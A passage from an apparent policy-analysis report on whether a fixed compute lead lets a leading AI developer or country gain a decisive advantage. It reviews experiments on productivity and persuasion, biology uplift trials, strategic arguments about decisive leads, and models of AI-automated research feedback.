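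Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run two experiments on how a model's training compute affects the work of people who use it, both reported under the title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI help, and together they completed 1,800 short tasks. In Merali (2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as writing reports, testing hypotheses and making slides, again with one of 13 models or none. Professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale in both experiments.

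| Outcome | Effect of ten times the training compute | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Translators' time per task | 12.3% less | 0.001 |
| Quality of translations | 0.25 points higher | below 0.001 |
| Translators' earnings per minute | 16.1% higher | 0.001 |
| Consultants', analysts' and managers' time per task | about 6% less | about 0.31 |
| Quality of analytical work by AI alone | 0.51 points higher | below 0.01 |
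| Quality of the same work by people using AI | no clear change | about 0.85 |

If the 12.3% saving holds at every scale, a translator using the follower's model at R = 10 always takes about 14% longer than one using the leader's, or little more than a minute on a ten-minute text. Slower translators saved more of their time (21.1%) than faster ones (4.9%).

The estimate for the other professions is much weaker. Its p-value is 0.31, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance even if compute had no effect. The evidence that newer models save time is better, at about 8% for each year of progress, but this includes the effect of better methods. Merali attributes 56% of that yearly gain to compute, a share that is also imprecise because it is calculated from the imprecise 6% estimate.

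When AI did the analytical tasks alone, its grades rose with compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the work of weak models but made the work of the strongest ones worse. The leader's advantage in quality therefore disappeared when a person produced the final version. It could return if employers let AI work alone, although grades cannot rise much further on a scale that ends at 7.

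Both experiments used short tasks. In the later one, people could use the models only through a basic chat interface, which may explain why AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software. On those tasks, access to any model raised earnings by $0.34 a minute, which was not statistically significant, compared with $1.58 on analytical tasks.

### Persuasion gains little from compute

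For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) recruited 25,982 American adults. Some of them read a message of about 200 words by one of 24 models and then gave their opinion on a political issue. A model with ten times as many parameters shifted support for the issue by about 2.9 percentage points more, or 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters.

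They describe this as "sharply diminishing returns", but the relationship is log-linear, so a model with ten times the parameters would always be 2.9 points ahead. Their separate evidence for an approaching ceiling is that larger models seemed more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic more reliably, and the leading models already did so every time.

Conversation appears to leave more room for improvement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults to test how well 19 models could change people's views on 707 issues. Across all models, ten times the effective training compute added 1.59 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but among models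 that companies had trained with their own methods it was 0.32 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The companies' methods seem to matter more than compute. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, slightly more than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A follower could make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage with a fairly inexpensive technique.

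A slightly less persuasive conversation still has most of its effect, unlike a half-finished attack. If the leader's model shifted opinion by 10 points per conversation and the follower's by 8.4, the follower could achieve the same total shift with 19% more conversations. A small deficit matters more when rivals compete for the same audience and the result is close. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that access to the most powerful AI could decide such contests.

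That study compared AI with people across 18,978 conversations. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters and raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. But the debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it no longer beat debaters who had trained against it, so its advantage came largely from how much information it could deliver. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model would beat a weaker one that writes just as fast.

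### When other bottlenecks dominate

In some work, access to any model has made little difference to the final result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked on their own for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five laboratory tasks related to producing viruses. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

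The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction, from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times it. A pooled analysis of all five tasks, which was not planned in advance, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

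The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. As in the simulated network attack, attempts can get further before many of them succeed, so a real gain may not show up in the main outcome. A lack of practical skill doesn't fully explain the missing gain in that outcome, because the models also often recommended the wrong materials. Better models might not make that mistake.

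Novices gained much more on computer-only tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Users of a follower's weaker model could therefore get many fewer correct answers on a computer but complete almost as many experiments, as long as laboratory work remains the bottleneck. Neither experiment tested this directly, because both compared AI with no AI. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of the effect models from late 2026 would have.

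### Opponents, defenders and copies

Real opponents would respond to what a model does. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection but no security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In the persuasion experiments, each person talked with only one side, so no rival could answer the arguments. When elite debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them, its measured lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, although the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

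Defenders can use AI too. AISI describes the lag between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. If they use that time to find and repair the flaws that a weaker model could exploit, the follower may gain little from reaching the leader's old level. Defenders also may not need the best model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's models.

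The tests also measure single attempts, although a developer with more inference compute can run more copies. That advantage depends partly on price. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but the extra attempts would not help if every copy got stuck at the same step.

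If both sides spend the same amount of compute per attempt, the side with more compute can run more copies of its model, and that advantage multiplies any advantage in reliability. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's inference compute, and its model completes six attacks in ten while the follower's completes one. If each side attacks many separate networks, the leader completes 60 times as many attacks, even though its model is only months ahead. The same arithmetic applies to defenders who use copies to find and repair flaws. None of the tests shows whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, or whether such attacks could decide a contest between states.

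## Strategic arguments about decisive leads

Some people think whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI could gain power over everyone else, perhaps permanently. Critics find this vague. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says supporters of the American chip controls expected "unspecified" advantages from getting there first. Stating what kind of threshold the claim assumes makes it easier to test.

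### Three kinds of threshold

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to break into a certain type of network. If both sides keep growing, both eventually reach it, so a constant compute ratio only delays the follower.

A relative threshold depends on the opponent's capability. To win a drone battle, for example, a system has to be better than the one it faces, so a follower that improves every year can still lose every battle if the leader stays ahead.

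A self-reinforcing threshold is a level of capability at which the leader's AI starts to widen the lead, for example by speeding up the leader's research or earning money to buy more chips.

Within hacking alone, finding flaws in old software requires an absolute level of capability, breaking into a network whose defenders also use AI requires enough capability relative to theirs, and stealing a rival's research could enlarge the lead.

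### What fits into a delay

JPMorganChase warns that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could widen asymmetries between countries overnight, but says China will develop comparable technology and the competition will then shift again. China may catch up soon, since Noahpinion reports that Zhipu already claims its GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws.

An absolute threshold is therefore decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible before the follower arrives. Having the model is not enough, because armed forces and companies also need time to put it into use. The period in which only the leader can use the capability is

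exclusive period = lag + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

The leader's advantage lasts equally long whether both sides take three weeks or three years to field a new system, though slow fielding gives the follower time to prepare a defence. A difference in fielding time matters more. If the follower is seven months behind but needs only four months to field a system that takes the leader twelve, the follower will have it in use a month before the leader.

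Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, assumes that a government could put a new capability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms "onto the field in weeks, not years". Experience with software supports this. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. But drones also need factories, spare parts and trained crews. If a military had a frontier model for longer than the lag and still did not use it in operations, that would be evidence against Anthropic's assumption.

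An absolute threshold can also be the size of a single training run. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons but not as many as its rival. CSIS forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, while the leading American training runs used only about 100,000. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute can pool all its chips to match any run that uses less than 1/R of the leader's total. At R = 10, the follower cannot match the leader only when a single run uses more than a tenth of the leader's compute. CSIS expects that one frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 and that China will then struggle to compete. At a constant compute ratio, that conclusion follows only if the largest run uses a growing share of the leader's chips.

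### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the level required depends on the situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom's account of how a project could reach that level is mainly about speed.

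*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's argument that if AI progress accelerates sharply, a project that starts only slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. In some past technology races, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. Suppose the lag is seven months. If a measure of capability doubles every seven months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 128 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about a billion times.

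These figures assume the follower has to repeat the leader's progress on its own. Suppose instead that both sides get better algorithms at the same time, and that effective compute begins to grow a thousandfold a year. A tenfold compute ratio then gives a lag of only four months, and the leader's effective compute is still ten times the follower's. So rapid progress makes a modest compute lead decisive only if the follower cannot get the methods behind that progress.

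In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom wrote that if everyone has the same algorithms, unequal compute and data are the main remaining sources of difference. But he thought a small group was more likely to pull far ahead through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's compute.

The lag in months is a good test of his argument. If the lag stays the same as progress speeds up, the capability gap is growing. A proportionally shorter lag would mean that methods are spreading and the leader is not pulling away. So far the evidence mildly favours a growing gap. On Epoch AI's index, the lag has stayed near seven months, while the doubling time of the time horizon has fallen from about seven months to about four. If Chinese models follow the same path, a seven-month lag, which used to mean a twofold difference in horizons, would now mean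 a 3.4-fold difference.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed an opposing view to KatjaGrace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

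That figure depends on the starting budget. According to Chan's testimony, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. A 15-fold increase from there would reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano's objection is therefore much stronger against a single small laboratory than against a country whose largest companies act together. KatjaGrace adds that even extremely capable AI might give nobody a strategic advantage, because many parties could control copies of it.

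Few historical cases are clear tests. Readers of the summary cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the conquerors owed much of their success to disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies. The Spanish technological lead was also far longer than a few months.

A lead can also be useful even if it doesn't let the leader dominate. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. With a seven-month lead, it could do this and still be a month ahead, but with a lead of less than six months, it would fall behind if it waited. Safety measures might also make a system slower. A leader with ten times the compute could accept a tenfold slowdown and still do as much work as a follower with an equally good model, but it could not make up for the hundredfold slowdown in another of Bostrom's examples.

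### When the first to arrive pulls further ahead

CNAS (2025) expects compute advantages to start a self-reinforcing cycle. It expects the capability gap between the United States and China to widen if technical trends continue and chip controls increasingly hinder China. Anthropic likewise writes that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage", because labs with more compute can run more experiments and increasingly use their own models for research.

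Reaching such a threshold first does not necessarily lengthen the lag. Suppose AI makes research four times as fast once a developer reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there seven months before the follower. By the time the follower arrives, the leader has made 28 months' worth of progress at the old pace. But the follower now also works four times as fast, so it covers that distance in seven months. The distance between them has quadrupled, yet the lag is unchanged, so the leader still has only seven months to use its larger advantage.

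The lag can grow only if being first gives the leader something that the follower does not get when it reaches the same level. Anthropic suggests several ways this could happen: advanced AI could speed up semiconductor research, the best researchers could move to where the frontier is, and more countries could buy American AI and support the rules that America and its allies set. Better or more plentiful chips would raise the compute ratio R, so the first effect falls outside the constant-R case.

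The argument assumes that these gains outweigh what the follower recovers through copying, distillation and its own research. If AI systems took over much more of the research and the lag stayed at seven months, that assumption would look wrong.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, the United States has tightened its controls and disrupted distillation, and its lead over China is 12 to 24 months and growing. If an American laboratory then makes an advance comparable to Mythos Preview, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects this lead to deter aggression, give Washington leverage over Beijing, and give democracies time to set the rules for AI and protect their networks.

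In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. The United States then gains no security advantage from AI despite developing it first. Anthropic also worries that companies in such a close race would take fewer safety precautions.

If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the lag formula implies that a 12-month lead requires an effective compute ratio of 14, and a 24-month lead requires a ratio of 196. Anthropic cites a study in which stronger restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That ratio would produce a lead of just under 11 months, even if distillation stopped completely. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the same ratio would produce a lead of 18 months. Most of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months therefore depends on slower growth,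 a higher ratio or a lead that reinforces itself.

The other premise is that a lead of this length would have lasting effects. Anthropic expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises much of Washington's strategy but also questions whether the first country across a line wins a permanent advantage. If no single moment decides the contest, a lead matters only if the leader uses it to build things that last after the follower catches up, such as alliances, markets and defences.

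The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, twice as long as the longest lead in Anthropic's range. During that time it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. This one case is weak evidence about AI, which has far more civilian uses than the bomb, but it counts against the assumption that a large technological lead makes a rival more willing to accept rules. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

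### Altman on the value of intelligence

In *Three Observations*, Altman related intelligence to the logarithm of resources and wrote that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", meaning that each extra point of intelligence multiplies the value by more than the last one did. His argument does not depend on a threshold. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in compute adds one point of intelligence, I.

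| How value grows | Value at 1, 2, 3 and 4 points | Leader's value divided by follower's, at R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, as 2^I | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Super-exponentially, as 2^(I²) | 2, 16, 512, 65,536 | 8, 32, 128 |

If the compute ratio is constant and growth is exponential, the leader's model is always worth twice as much as the follower's. With super-exponential growth, the value of the leader's model relative to the follower's keeps rising, even though the compute ratio stays the same.

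Altman gave no data for the claim. He used it to explain why exponentially growing investment in AI should continue, and his own company depends on that investment. If he is right and intelligence keeps rising linearly, the value people get from AI should grow by a higher percentage every year, so a steady or falling growth rate would be evidence against his claim.

AI can also be valuable to society without giving its developer an advantage. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that few people now think about the companies that make it. He also observes that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a year from now a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can buy as much of today's best AI as the leader can buy today.

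### Equal models, unequal workforces

Lennart Heim, who also worked on Pilz and colleagues' paper, argues that the United States could keep a large advantage even if the capability gap disappeared. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. Similarly, China can train a competitive model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train one, but it has much less left for experiments and for serving users.

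Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees. With roughly ten times as much compute as China, the United States could employ roughly ten times as many of them, in fields from drug discovery to AI research. (A chart in the article gives the American share of compute as 77% and the Chinese share as 12%, a ratio of only 6.4.) On this view, a constant compute ratio keeps its value even when benchmark scores converge.

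The argument assumes that output rises roughly in proportion to the number of AI workers. That may not hold if laboratories, factories or managers cannot keep up. If output rises only with the square root of AI labour, ten times as many workers produce about 3.2 times as much. Large amounts of idle compute in the United States would be evidence against Heim's view, as would a tenfold difference in AI use with little difference in output.

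Heim also predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, but Epoch AI's index still showed a 7-point gap in December 2025. The error barely weakens his main argument, which is that matching American models would change little.

Heim looks at total compute, while CSIS looks at the largest single training run. They disagree about whether one model that crosses a capability threshold would decide the contest. If it would, the number of chips a country can gather in one place matters, but total compute matters if the contest depends on how much work AI does across the economy.

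### Diffusion through an economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies whole economies over decades, focusing on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses throughout the economy. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025), he said that the countries that led past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. He therefore focuses on institutions for education and training. *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* presents diffusion as the driver of long-term productivity growth, and economic power as the kind of power that a country can most easily convert into other kinds.

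A short lead may then matter little. Suppose that adoption of a new kind of AI rises evenly from nothing to complete use over ten years. A country that starts seven months late but adopts at the same pace is about 6 percentage points behind for most of that period. If it needs only eight years, it overtakes the leader about three years after the leader started.

Ding's argument could still support American optimism, but on the basis of institutions and skills instead of chips. ChinaTalk reports his finding that China is much weaker at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. He calls the combination of strong innovation and weak diffusion a "diffusion deficit", and argues that a rising power with this problem is less likely to sustain its rise. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) adds that, in his view, China's own approach puts innovation first. In EIG's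 *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he described China as still a fast follower in AI.

Anthropic accepts part of this. It considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but warns that China could overcome having less intelligent models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

Ding's argument depends on AI needing the same slow changes in skills and organisation as earlier technologies. It would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if AI systems could do whole jobs without such changes. It also applies less to uses that need only a few expert teams, such as cyberattacks or AI research. The clearest evidence against it would be one country pulling ahead economically within a year or two of getting better models, while its rival used slightly weaker ones just as widely.

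### Retaliation and defence

Another obstacle to a decisive military lead is that both the United States and China have nuclear missiles on submarines, which they hide so that some would survive a surprise attack. To disarm such a rival, an attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon before the rival could use it. If the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the chance of destroying each weapon is 99.9%, the chance that none survives is 90%.

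A leader that can destroy 99% of the targets would therefore still face a 63% chance of retaliation. But when p is close to 1, a small improvement greatly changes the outcome, as it did in the 32-step network attack. A lead of a few months could in principle provide that improvement, but the attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions and would have to trust its own estimate of p. The defender could also add weapons or decoys, and with 1,000 targets, even p = 0.999 gives only a 37% chance that none survives.

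This limit assumes that hidden weapons stay hidden and fail independently. AI that could reliably track submarines, or disable a whole command system at once, would make a short lead far more dangerous.

A lead may also fail to protect the leader. Bostrom considers the possibility that some technologies favour attack over defence, such as an engineered organism that is cheap to make but extremely expensive to protect against. A follower that reaches the absolute level of capability needed to build such a technology can do great harm, however far ahead the leader is. The leader benefits from its head start only if it uses the time to build defences or to prevent others from getting the technology.

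For a country that mainly wants to avoid defeat, being close behind may be enough. In *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Farquharson summarises a Chinese analysis that recommends seeking approximate parity with the United States in the most urgent areas instead of trying to crush it. This strategy works if the important thresholds are absolute and the follower reaches them soon after the leader, but it fails if they are relative and the slightly better side wins nearly every time.

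A follower that believes it is about to lose such a contest also has a reason to act before the leader crosses the threshold, for example by sabotaging data centres or stealing models. The leader may not know how much time it has. CSIS expects China to conceal major breakthroughs, so the United States might discover them one to two years late, a delay as long as the lead Anthropic hopes to secure.

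## Models and laboratory data on AI-accelerated research

The claim that a lead can reinforce itself rests mainly on research feedback, the use of AI to speed up AI research. If the leader has ten times the follower's physical compute, how much the effective compute ratio grows depends on how quickly research gets harder, how much of it needs experiments, and how soon the leader's ideas reach the follower.

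### An illustrative model

Let K be a developer's physical compute and S the level of its software, so that its effective compute is K × S. Suppose that

growth rate of S = K^λ × S^(−β).

The exponent λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, and β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find. The example uses λ = 0.5 and β = 1, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Four times the compute then doubles the speed of research, and doubling S halves that speed. The example also assumes that neither developer learns from the other.

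If K grows exponentially, S eventually does too, in proportion to K^(λ/β). With λ/β = 0.5 and R = 10, the leader's software becomes 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as good as the follower's, which makes the effective compute ratio about 32. The leader can run more experiments, so a fixed physical compute ratio produces a larger effective ratio even before AI does any research.

Now let AI supply the research labour. Better software gets more research out of every chip, so K × S replaces K:

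growth rate of S = (K × S)^λ × S^(−β) = K^λ × S^(−(β − λ)).

The feedback cancels part of the growing difficulty, so S now grows in proportion to K^(λ/(β − λ)). The leader's software becomes ten times as good as the follower's, which makes the effective ratio 100.

| λ/β | Effective ratio before automation (R = 10) | Effective ratio after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 100 |
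| 0.75 | 56 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | never settles |

Feedback can therefore widen the gap until it settles at a new constant, or widen it without limit. In the first case, the gap takes years to settle. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and each developer automates its research when it reaches the same level of software, the follower automates 17 months after the leader. By then the effective ratio has risen from 32 to about 43, and five years after the leader automated, it is about 93.

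The lag stays at 17 months because the follower passes through the same stages later, as in the earlier example of a fourfold research speed-up. The actual lag between American and Chinese models is about seven months, which suggests that assuming no exchange of ideas greatly overstates the follower's lag.

### Can software progress sustain itself?

Researchers at the research organisation Forethought have studied the extreme case in which software progress keeps accelerating without any growth in compute. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated how fast this might happen. In their scenario, a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally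 capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast.

Their central parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It corresponds to λ/β in the illustrative model. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last.

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate from 1.4, a figure for image-recognition models, and double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers. Improvements after the main training run raise it to 4. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software approaches its limits. Several of these adjustments are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so a modest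 error in any of them could reverse the answer. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

With their median values for the other parameters, progress accelerates only weakly at r = 1.2, where each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At r = 0.4 each doubling takes 37% longer, and at r = 3.6 it takes 14% less time. Much of the fast progress in their results comes from the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, which they put at between twofold and 32-fold, with a median of eightfold. They estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

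*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several estimates of r, including two from an Epoch AI essay by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimated from | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models and AI prices (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
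| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. The outcome for a fixed compute ratio is very uncertain. At r = 0.4, the effective ratio in the illustrative model rises from 25 to 46 and stays there, but at any value in the lower four rows it never stabilizes.

### Research needs experiments

These estimates could all be too high if AI researchers have to wait for compute. Testing ideas takes compute, so even a million copies of an AI researcher cannot test much on a fixed stock of it. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether it can.

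Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one replaces the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, and software progress can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the change in compute per employee indicates how willing the laboratories were to substitute one for the other.

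The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depends on how compute is measured. With raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. With the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its best models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

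The two versions also have different consequences at R = 10. If raw compute limits research, the leader's research is faster. If the number of near-frontier experiments limits it, the leader has no such advantage, because that number is research compute divided by training compute, and the leader has ten times as much of both. With equal numbers of researchers, the two would then improve their algorithms at the same pace, and the effective ratio would stay at ten. The leader could pull ahead in research only by making its flagship models smaller than its compute allows.

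Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But if it changed over the decade, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because their assumption holds the number of such experiments fixed.

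Interviews provide rougher but more direct evidence. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If they are right, a leader with ten times the compute of an equally staffed follower does research about 1.7 times as fast. The illustrative model uses an assumed ratio of 3.2 for developers with equally good software.

### When AI can do only part of the work

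Full automation may be years away, and the importance of a fixed compute ratio can change before then. Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Progress can accelerate without more compute or staff only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks.

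Tadepalli's formula for research output can also show how much difference a tenfold compute ratio makes at each stage. In this example, the leader and the follower have the same number of human researchers. The leader's chips supply 100 times as much labour as its human staff, and the follower's chips supply ten times as much. The calculation uses Tadepalli's baseline for how easily one research task can substitute for another.

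| Share of research tasks AI can do | Leader's research output divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 6.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 |

When people must do half the tasks, a tenfold advantage in AI labour adds less than a third to research output. The same advantage raises output almost tenfold once AI does 99% of the tasks. A steady capability gap during years of little automation is therefore weak evidence about how the gap will change later under a constant compute ratio. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), METR's simple forecast is that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

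Tadepalli compared growth rates to judge whether progress could sustain itself. Efficiency on fixed tasks has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining progress. For capability, Tadepalli used the lengths of METR's test tasks and estimated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

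Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, and the return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. Estimates of efficiency growth alone differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it does not address the objection that Whitfill and Wu examined. It represents a superhuman researcher only as a more efficient one, which may understate the effect of AI that chooses research directions better than any person can.

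### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, asks whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. It multiplies three quantities and checks whether the product exceeds 1:

- how much algorithms improve for each proportional increase in research effort, which it sets at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
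- how much research effort rises with each point on Epoch AI's capability index;
- how many points the index rises when effective compute grows, which is 6.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm, or 15 points for a tenfold increase.

With the outer two factors fixed, the middle one must be at least 1/6.5 for the product to reach 1, or about 15% more research effort per index point. To estimate its actual value, the economists used Anthropic staff's own estimate that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% a point and a product of about 0.56. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would halve the product to 0.28.

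By this estimate, the feedback loop speeds up progress but would die out without more compute or people. In the illustrative model, a feedback strength of 0.5 widens the effective ratio to a new constant, so a strength of about 0.56 would also widen it to a constant if the strength didn't change. The economists expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve.

However, this conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The paper assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year but also lists a tenfold estimate. Tenfold progress from the same research effort would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. The fourfold gain also comes from staff who used Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the 16 points may not correspond to that gain. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" in a note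 for METR (2026). They consider the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

At the paper's slope of 6.5, an effective ratio of 32 would correspond to a gap of about 22 points on Epoch AI's index, and a ratio of 100 to about 30 points. The actual US–China gap was only 6 or 7 points around the turn of 2026, which corresponds to an effective ratio of between 2.5 and 3. The slope mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods over time, so the exact ratio means little. But the follower seems to have recovered most of whatever the leader had gained from its own research by then.

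### What the laboratories report

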